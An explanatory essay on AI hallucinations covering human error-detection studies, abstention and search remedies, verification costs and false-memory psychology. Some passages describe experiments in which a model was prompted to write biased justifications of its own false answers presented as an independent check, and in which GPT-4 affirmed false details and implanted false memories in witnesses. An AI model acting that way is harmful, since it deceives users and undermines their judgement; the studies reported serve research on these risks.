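The same experiment provides better evidence that traces persuade readers. Participants also said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures imply that they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they said the trace had helped, but 53% and 22% when they said it hadn't. A trace may therefore be useful mainly when something in it looks wrong, while a convincing one gives the reader almost no help in judging whether the answer is right. However, participants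 rated the trace after judging the answer, and those who had already accepted the answer may have rated the trace more favorably.

Participants' knowledge of the problem affected their accuracy more than most of the explanations did. Those who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when shown only the answer. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly with only the answer and 59% with a trace.

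### Judging an answer with evidence at hand

People judge AI answers better when they can compare them with the source itself. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, asked 162 Americans to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, such as the study's location and main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were false.

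The researchers told the model to write plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. One article was about capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland. Its main finding was that putting out other food for predators cut their raids on nests from 53% to 22%. The false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

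One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and the last saw a model's explanation of the answer. The final two columns of the table are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were false.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
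|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the problem, since it barely differed between the groups. People with the explanation accepted almost every answer, which was the right decision for 70% of the answers. But they accepted more than twice as many false answers as people with the article, and about three times as many as people with the paragraphs. They were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they trusted the AI more. The effect was largest for lists and summaries. For single facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

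The explanations had an unfair advantage because participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers prompted it to justify its answers. It sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a biased defence when they believe it is an independent check. An honest checker might have helped them. But a user who asks a chatbot to explain its own answer is in a similar position, and may also mistake the reply for a check.

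Search results give readers evidence from outside the model. Nahar and colleagues asked 560 American adults to rate nine chatbot answers each, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were genuine, and the other six contained minor or major hallucinations that the researchers had prompted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran its own searches.

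| Average accuracy rating | Genuine answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated major hallucinations in the middle of the scale on average. Seeing results lowered their ratings of false answers whether or not they had searched for themselves, but only those who had searched rated genuine answers higher. The improvement was modest, given that about 91% of the searches returned at least one result with a correct answer. People still rated minor hallucinations about 3.4, though a middling score is defensible for an answer that is wrong in one detail.

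Participants were least confident about minor hallucinations, so they may have sensed that these were harder to judge. Those who most enjoyed analytical thinking were better at spotting major hallucinations but not minor ones, yet they were more confident about every kind of answer.

The search results also lowered people's overall rating of the chatbot, which was 3.55 out of 5 without the results and about 3.3 with them. A company that makes errors easier to find may therefore lose some of its users' goodwill, much as a company that lets its model decline to answer loses points on accuracy tests.

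### Errors that do not register

People can miss an error even when they have just seen the evidence against it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds, then a description of it, one word at a time. They then asked whether the description matched the picture. A small vision-language model had written the descriptions, and half of them contained a mistake, such as an object that wasn't there or the wrong number of things.

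Participants judged 84% of the 120 descriptions correctly. The results for each type of mistake imply that they caught about 88% of the false descriptions and wrongly rejected about 20% of the accurate ones. The 84% is well above the 54% to 60% that Palod and colleagues found across their five groups, as expected when readers have just seen what the text describes.

Electrodes on participants' scalps recorded their brain activity as they read. When participants caught a hallucination, the false word produced a stronger response than words in accurate descriptions did, starting within about a tenth of a second. A second difference appeared at around two-tenths of a second. Researchers usually associate both responses with attention. The hallucinations that participants missed did not produce the stronger early responses.

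Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that a missed hallucination never triggers the normal process of checking a fact. If so, the reader has read past the false word without judging whether it was true. Advice to think harder about suspicious claims would then be of little use, because nothing seemed suspicious.

The evidence for this is limited. Each person missed only about seven false descriptions, which is very few for averaging such noisy signals. The recordings also can't show whether the weak response caused the miss. Participants may have forgotten a detail of the photograph or briefly stopped concentrating. And when someone reads a claim about a subject they know nothing about, such as a stranger's date of birth, this kind of early warning could not occur, because they have no memory that a false word could contradict.

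### Why readers stop looking

Everyone in these experiments knew their task was to look for errors, and between 30% and 67% of the answers were false. In everyday use, errors are rarer and people are usually trying to get something else done, so they probably miss a larger share of the errors.

Looking for errors can make a reader's decisions worse. People whom Irons and colleagues gave the full article accepted 91% of right answers and rejected 74% of wrong ones. If an AI is right 95% of the time, readers with the same skill would make the correct decision on about 90% of its answers (0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 74%). If they accepted every answer without reading the article, they would be correct on 95%. At this level of skill, judging each answer beats accepting them all only if the AI is right less than about 89% of the time.

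The calculation gives equal weight to believing a false answer and rejecting a true one, so a reader who considers the first much worse should keep checking for errors. It also assumes that readers are equally strict however often they find errors. People who rarely find one will probably reject fewer answers, accepting more right ones but also more wrong ones. Users of a more accurate model can therefore see fewer false answers but believe a larger share of them.

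Over-trust means believing a source to be more reliable than it is. A reader can accept every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time without over-trusting it, but treating each answer as certain, or assuming that the 95% applies to every subject, is over-trust. Someone who has asked a chatbot for twenty recipes and found them all good has learned little about how reliable it is on contract law. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, still gives a false answer to about 12% of that test's difficult questions, and readers can't easily tell from the prose when a conversation has moved from easy questions to hard ones.

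People followed incorrect advice from automated systems before chatbots existed. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, into why people do this. They either overlook the signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own.

### Errors that professionals let through

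Professionals also miss hallucinations, even though they know more than the participants in these experiments and have more to lose from a mistake. Courts sanctioned lawyers in New York in 2023 and in Texas in 2024 for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nahar and colleagues mention both as examples of the harm hallucinations do outside the laboratory.

Even lawyers can miss an invented case. There are far more court decisions than any lawyer can remember, so an unfamiliar name is no reason for suspicion. The citation has the right format, and the summary describes something a court might have decided. To catch invented cases, a lawyer has to look up every citation, including the ones that look fine.

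Consulting firms have made the same mistake. According to Leodex's *KPMG*, an online article about unverified AI output, EY, whose survey found that only 31% of people review what AI produces, withdrew a cybersecurity report in May 2026 after discovering that AI had fabricated 16 of its 27 citations. The same article mentions that Deloitte agreed to refund part of a government contract because one of its reports contained hallucinations. Even a small spot check would probably have exposed the problem in EY's report, since someone who looked up three of the 27 citations at random would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one fake.

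These cases can't show how often professionals miss hallucinations. Nobody knows how many they catch before publication, and the errors that become public are the ones that someone eventually looked up. Invented citations are also among the easiest hallucinations to expose. A slightly wrong account of a real court decision is harder to catch, since a reader who only confirms that the case exists won't notice the error.

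## What it costs to get fewer false answers

A developer could eliminate hallucinations by making a chatbot reply "I don't know" to everything, but it would then give no correct answers either. The useful remedies all have drawbacks too, though smaller ones.

### Prompting a model to abstain

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this instruction on PopQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that leans towards obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it for its best guess, to count how often it had abstained on a question it could answer correctly.

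Without the sentence, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got more than half of those answers wrong. With it, the model answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. But it also withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. Given the same sentence, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of the questions.

Zong and colleagues' own prompt, I-CALM, has three parts. It asks the model to state its confidence, lists five principles such as being responsible for one's words, and sets out a points scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 70% sure. The points exist only in the prompt, and the model is not trained on them. For comparison, they also tried a filter that ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and showed only the top ones, matching the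 number of answers given under I-CALM.

The table converts their rates for GPT-5 mini into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Method | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 453 | 517 | 30 | 3 |
| "I don't know" sentence | 226 | 64 | 710 | 257 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 86 |
| Confidence filter | 382 | 182 | 436 | 83 |

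Compared with no instruction, the plain sentence removed two wrong answers for every right answer lost, I-CALM removed 3.6, and the confidence filter removed 4.7. The filter had the best ratio on this model, but I-CALM's was better on Llama 3 8B and slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The plain sentence left the fewest wrong answers, so someone who cared only about avoiding wrong answers would choose it.

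A developer can't use the points to set an exact confidence threshold for answering, because the models don't seem to calculate which choice would score higher. In one version of the prompt, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering would beat abstaining only above 99% confidence. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. A right answer still earned only 1 point, so abstaining was always the better choice, but the model gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

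*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a software gate. The gate collects three answers to a question and another to a rephrased version of it. It then scores how well the answers agree and how many of their words appear in the supplied documents, and blocks the reply if the average score is too low. The documents clearly answered only ten of the 50 test questions.

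With the instruction alone, hallucinations on this test fell from 30% of questions to zero for GPT-4o and from 38% to zero for GPT-4o mini. Both models also wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The gate alone made no false abstentions on those ten questions, but it missed most of the errors that arose when two documents contradicted each other. The models picked one document and kept using it, so their answers agreed. The combined system blocks any answer that either part would block, so it keeps the instruction's false abstention. For both GPT-4o models, it scored 98%, the same as the instruction alone, but generated several times as much text. Only the older GPT-3.5 improved, hallucinating on two questions instead of three.

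GPT-3.5 gained more in a second test, which had 100 questions and no documents. It followed the instruction to abstain on 62 of them, and the gate blocked its replies to all 100. However, Hintsanen counted every answer in this test as a hallucination, including true ones, so a gate that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

### Whether users would accept more abstentions

The commercial objection to abstention is that people will leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know for one that always answers. Users notice every abstention but may never discover a false answer, so a chatbot that gives fewer false answers can seem less useful. People also rated the chatbot lower when Nahar and colleagues gave them search results, which suggests that people like a chatbot less when they can see its limits.

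One reply is that most requests are much easier than PopQA. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 contained at least one major false claim. If OpenAI could withhold exactly those responses, users would get no answer to about one request in 20, which seems unlikely to drive many of them away.

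But no known method flags every bad response and no good ones. Suppose a detector caught 80% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. The chatbot would then withhold about 13% of its responses, and roughly seven in ten of those would have been good. The objection is therefore strong when abstention is poorly targeted.

A chatbot can also leave out one doubtful claim and answer the rest, or search for the missing fact. Google has released Gemini 4 Argon, which fully answers only about half of the questions on AA-Omniscience, so at least one large company will offer a model that often holds back on hard questions. It is still unclear how many users would leave. A lawyer who could face sanctions for citing an invented case probably has more patience with "I don't know" than someone settling a bet.

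### Searching for the answer

Web search works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. Without search, GPT-5 got about half of it right in the test by Kalai and colleagues. There is little room left for improvement, because about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty.

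Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, each written after reading the previous reply, so every conversation contains three replies. The prompts require the model being tested to cite a source for its factual claims.

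For the first three subjects, software splits the replies into claims and searches for each cited source, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, a whole reply counts as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To save money, the researchers ran 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and sampled up to five claims per reply.

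| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Opus on programming. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may use search better.

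These rates are far higher than those OpenAI reports. Its 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 a rate of 1% or less on three public tests of long factual answers. In real ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect. HalluHard has harder questions and a stricter standard, under which a true claim still fails if the cited source doesn't support it. Its automatic judge also makes mistakes, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

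*Hallucination-Free?*, an earlier study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they searched legal documents before answering. The study tested products from 2024, so its figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers can buy now. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their legal questions from this study.

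### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search mostly fixes invented sources. The table shows how often each check failed on the research questions. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the failures in the first column.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support claim | Source is real but does not support claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47% |
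| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely cited papers that didn't exist, but almost half of its claims still had a real source that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would have trusted the model much more with search but still missed most of its errors.

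In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test, with the correct authors and year, but stated that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's creators required nearly the opposite, answers that would not change over time. The model's claim still sounds right to anyone who knows roughly what the test is for.

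Such errors are probably common because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details may appear only in the paper. A model can therefore learn a paper's topic without learning its findings. Search should help, but the models in the study could not open PDFs, and many papers are available mainly in that format, so a model may have only a title, an abstract or a few lines from a results page. Opus cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think explains much of the difference between the two models. Encyclopaedia articles are easier to read and to represent correctly, but a researcher may need the paper.

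Models can also repeat their own mistakes in long conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply came up again later, because the model bases each new reply on the whole conversation, including its earlier mistakes. Error rates rose over the conversation in subjects that required citations, but fell in programming as the follow-up questions moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

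Searching is cheap. Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents for the searches needed to judge around 120 claims in ten replies. Reading the results can cost more, because every page a model fetches becomes part of its prompt and the developer pays for each token. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. A 500-token answer then costs half a cent to write. If the model first reads five web pages of 3,000 tokens each, that adds 3 cents, making the answer seven times as expensive. The user also has to wait while the model searches and reads.

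### Longer reasoning

Models that reason before replying tend to hallucinate less, but more reasoning doesn't reliably reduce hallucinations further. Fan and colleagues varied the effort setting on the legal questions, without search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

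For GPT-5.2, most of the gain came from turning reasoning on. The rise at medium effort may be chance, since the claims come from only 100 conversations. Opus's results hardly changed, but its replies became more detailed, and it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, up from 734 at low effort. If replies get longer while the share of unsupported claims stays the same, the reader gets more unsupported claims in total.

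Reasoning models also did better in OpenAI's traffic data, with one exception. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made incorrect claims 4.5% of the time, against 9.6% for the version without reasoning. It also averaged more correct claims per response, 7.2 against 5.9, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. But OpenAI's older reasoning model, o3, had a rate of 12.7%, about the same as the 12.9% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before it replies. In HalluHard, the reasoning version of DeepSeek's model did no better than the ordinary one. How a developer trains a model to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon even had a higher hallucination rate at high reasoning effort than at medium.

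Developers pay for a model's reasoning at the same rate as the rest of its output. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 0.5 cents, or 5.5 cents if the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Repeated sampling and second checks

Comparing ten answers to the same question, as Farquhar and colleagues did, multiplies the cost of generating text by ten. At the same illustrative price, ten 500-token answers cost 5 cents instead of half a cent. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning behind each, they cost 55 cents instead of 5.5. A service that answers a million questions a day this way would pay $550,000 a day instead of $55,000. Falling prices reduce both amounts, but not the tenfold difference. Users need not wait ten times as long, because computers can generate the answers at the same time.

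The software also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. If it compares each new answer with one from every existing group, ten answers need 9 comparisons when they all agree and 45 when they all differ. Each comparison goes in both directions, so the total is 18 to 90 checks. A small model can do these with little computing power.

Two samples already provide much of the benefit. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 abstained whenever its two answers disagreed. It lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided, and used roughly twice the computation.

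If a model guesses a birthday at random, two samples will disagree 364 times out of 365, so drawing ten samples instead of two catches almost no additional false answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two samples will disagree only about 19% of the time, while ten will include at least one different answer 65% of the time. But a right answer that the model gives 90% of the time will fail the ten-sample test just as often. Extra samples measure the model's consistency more precisely, which helps only to the extent that its right answers are more consistent than its wrong ones.

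Checking an answer with a second model can cost much less than repeated sampling. The judge that Terven and colleagues trained reads a question and a short answer, then compares the scores of two tokens, "True" and "False", without writing anything. Most of its cost was in training. Checks against outside sources cost more. HalluHard's judge could search up to five times for each claim and read several documents each time. It still cost about a third as much as using an OpenAI model with web search for the same job, and it agreed slightly more often with human annotators on whether sources supported claims.

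### Training that moves the errors

Training a model to hallucinate less is expensive for the developer but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. However, training intended to improve one behaviour can worsen another. Fan and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Song and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding reasoning makes models abstain less often.

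A likely reason is that developers often train models to reason using problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. This training rewards guessing for the same reason most tests do. The model becomes better at mathematics but also more likely to answer questions on every other subject.

Reasoning can make a model abstain less, but this side effect is avoidable. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real works of art and research papers and others about made-up ones. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure works, while DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning.

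All the models were more likely to abstain on made-up works than on obscure real ones. An obscure real title may appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. Developers can easily produce fictional names in bulk, but training a model to reject them may therefore do little to reduce hallucinations on the questions where they are most common.

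Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on human-labelled examples can make it less factual when the examples contain knowledge that is new to it. This may be because the model learns to make confident statements about things it doesn't know.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a scoring rule that favoured abstaining over answering wrongly. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85, and an abstention earned nothing, so answering raised the model's expected score only when it was more than 85% likely to be right. The researchers ran four versions of the training three times each, varying how many replies the algorithm compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty depended on the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes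 produced a consistent improvement.

The experiment was small, with 504 questions and about 12,000 generated replies per run, so training at a large company's scale could still work. The separately trained judge did better on trivia, but its gains carried over poorly to real Google searches. Using a separate judge also leaves the answering model unchanged, so the training can't damage that model's other abilities.

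### Checking by hand

The most thorough remedy is for a person to check every claim, but this is slow. To test the HalluHard judge, two postgraduate students extracted and checked just over 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. This took them around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. In 7.5% of cases, they still disagreed about whether the source supported the claim.

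If a chatbot saves someone three hours on a report, checking 36 claims at five minutes each uses up the whole saving. Simpler facts take much less time to check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the relevant article open needed about 46 seconds for each correct judgement.

Most figures for ordinary work come from surveys by software companies. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the loss at 37% of the time that AI saves, or about a week and a half per employee each year, which is a little over an hour per 40-hour week. According to Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), this includes time spent rewriting as well as fact-checking and correcting errors.

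Other surveys report much higher numbers. In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, more than 1,100 American AI users said they spent an average of four and a half hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 48% of finance professionals surveyed by the accounting software company Sage said they spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% said more than 30. Some of them were probably counting checks that finance departments already did before they had AI.

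The estimates range from about one hour a week to 15 or more. The surveys covered different people and asked about different things, and none separates false statements from dull writing or the wrong format. They also rely on people's memory of how they spent their time. Still, they suggest that checking and rework take up a real part of the time saved, though usually not all. In Workday's figures, 63% of the time saved remains, and 92% of the people in Zapier's survey said AI makes them more productive.

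### Where the dollar estimates come from

The most widely repeated estimate is that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, attributes it to research compiled by Four Dots, which attributes it to AllAboutAI, a website. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits "Nova Spivack's research", but Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, also took the number from AllAboutAI.

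The figure therefore comes from one website, though several sources appear to agree on it. Spivack calls the losses "documented", but neither that article nor the others explain what counted as a loss, which businesses were examined or how the world total was calculated. Without that information, the number can't be used with confidence. ViviScape adds a projection that losses would reach $112 billion in 2025, which has the same problem.

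A second popular figure is that dealing with hallucinations costs a company $14,200 a year per employee. Spivack attributes this to the research firm Forrester, again without describing the method. ViviScape presents it as the cost of spending 4.3 hours a week on checking. At 224 hours a year, that works out to about $63 an hour, so the figure may be little more than an estimate of hours multiplied by a wage.

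Two other estimates can at least be traced to surveys. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab put the cost of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, at $186 per employee per month. They based this on an average of two hours to deal with each incident. Workslop can be free of false statements, so the $186 does not measure the cost of hallucination.

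The other is a British estimate of £29 billion a year in wages, from the AI company UnlikelyAI. Onrec explains that respondents guessed how long employees in their organisation spend on AI each week. The averages were 2 hours 41 minutes using it and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its output. UnlikelyAI scaled the second figure to the workforce of all businesses with at least 250 employees. At £20 an hour for 50 weeks, two and a half hours a week costs £2,500 per person, so a total of £29 billion requires nearly 12 million people. Any error in the respondents' guesses is multiplied by that number.

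These estimates also contradict one another. If hallucinations cost $14,200 per employee, fewer than five million employees would account for the entire global total of $67.4 billion, leaving nothing for lawsuits, refunds or bad decisions. The £29 billion that large British businesses are estimated to spend on checking and redoing AI output would alone be more than half of that total.

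## What false answers do to memory and belief

A reader who accepts a false answer may keep using it long after the chat ends. For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how false information affects memory and belief. Four of their findings are relevant to hallucinations: the misinformation effect, source confusion, the illusory truth effect and the continued influence of corrected claims.

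### How a false detail changes a memory

The misinformation effect is the change in a person's memory of an event after they encounter false information about it. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) demonstrated it in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* by showing 195 students 30 colour slides of a traffic accident. About half saw a red Datsun at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in a second version, the yield sign. About half the students read the version that named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before.

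The right slide was picked by 75% of people whose question had named the right sign and 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. The 34-point gap reflects both the harm of naming the wrong sign and the benefit of naming the right one, which reminds people of what they saw. In a later experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues included a group whose question mentioned no sign. Compared with that group, misleading wording lowered accuracy and correct wording raised it. Misleading wording lowered accuracy more when it came just before the final test than just after the slides, either because the memory of the slides had faded by then or because the false detail was fresher.

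The finding has held up well. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the 648-student experiment online, using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, which pools experiments published between 1975 and 2025, also concludes that the effect is reliable. Its size varies greatly between experiments, but it tends to be larger where the comparison group remembers the event well, because people then have more accurate memory to lose.

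Some false memories appear months after the misinformation. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) interviewed 249 soldiers two months after they returned from Afghanistan, and included subtle misinformation about an event that had never happened. Seven months later, 26% of the soldiers reported having experienced the event, although they had denied it in the interview.

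People are more likely to absorb a false detail if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Blatant errors may also be dangerous. Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, discusses a replication by O'Donnell and Chan that failed to confirm an earlier finding that people resist them.

A chatbot could cause the same effect whenever it discusses something the user has already seen. Suppose a manager reads a company report that gives revenue of 14 million, then asks a chatbot for a summary, which gives 40 million instead. A month later, the manager may remember having read 40 million in the report. If the chatbot invents a stranger's birthday, however, the user has no memory to change and only learns a false date.

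### Forgetting where a claim came from

Source confusion means remembering a claim but misremembering where it came from. Loftus and colleagues tested for it in an experiment with 90 people, because the misled students might have remembered the right sign and merely gone along with the question. After the usual test, participants read an explanation of the study, then stated which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the question had mentioned. Seventeen people had read a misleading question and picked the wrong slide. Only two of them (12%) got both parts right, which is about what random guessing among the six possible combinations of answers would produce.

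*False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* summarises a common explanation, the source monitoring framework. On this account, people store a memory with information about when, where and how they acquired it, and use that information to work out its origin when they recall it. If the information is poor, they can mistake a detail from a questionnaire for one from the accident.

Distrust of chatbots is a reader's main defence against their false claims, and source confusion can remove it. Someone who distrusts chatbots may discount the claim that coal coke has a heating value of 28.0 million Btu per short ton. If they later remember the number but believe it came from an engineering handbook, they no longer have that reason to doubt it. An invented citation makes this mistake easier because it supplies a false source along with the false claim.

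People also lose track of what a chatbot contributed to their work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people developed ideas with and without AI and later tried to say which were which. They misattributed some, even though most used AI tools regularly. The experiment concerned authorship rather than truth, but a person who mistakes a chatbot's idea for their own is unlikely to check it.

### Repetition and the feeling of truth

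The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it more than once. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students judge the truth of 60 statements, and say how sure they were, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible but too obscure for most students to know. Some appeared in every session. Ratings of these repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others didn't change.

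Other researchers have since found the effect after gaps of several months, with sources that participants knew to be unreliable, and even when the statement first appeared with a qualifier that cast doubt on it. So adding "I'm not certain" to a chatbot's guess may protect the user less if the guess comes up again.

Whether a false answer comes up again depends on the kind of error. A guessed birthday usually changes from one answer to the next, so repetition doesn't make any single date more convincing. A stable error, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, can reach many users in the same form, and repetition can make it more convincing. Errors can also repeat within a single chat. Fan and colleagues found that models reused some of their own incorrect references in later replies.

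### Corrections that leave something behind

People can continue to rely on a claim after learning that it is false. In a classic 1988 experiment, A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard. A later one stated that the cupboard had been empty, but gave no other cause for the fire. When participants then answered questions, many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, including some who remembered the correction.

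A hallucination can play the same part in someone's reasoning. A lawyer who builds an argument on an invented case may delete the citation after discovering the mistake but keep the unsupported argument. Similarly, a patient who learns that a chatbot was wrong about the cause of a symptom could keep relying on that explanation if they have no other.

### A chatbot that questions witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on chatbots and false memories. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. After a short game of Pac-Man, three groups of 50 answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped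 off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group answered in an online survey, the second to a scripted chatbot, and the third to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each reply. A fourth group wasn't questioned at this stage.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to defend the false details. If a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot said this was correct and that the camera had probably captured the vehicle. When another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

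All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the average number of false details, out of five, that participants reported remembering.

| Questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

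On the first day, people questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned. Much of that difference comes from the misleading questions, which doubled the number of false memories even when a survey asked them. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions but gave no feedback, so comparing the two chatbots best isolates the effect of GPT-4's replies. By that comparison, the replies added about 0.5 false memories per person, an increase of roughly a third. The 36.4% is a share of answers to the five critical questions, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled.

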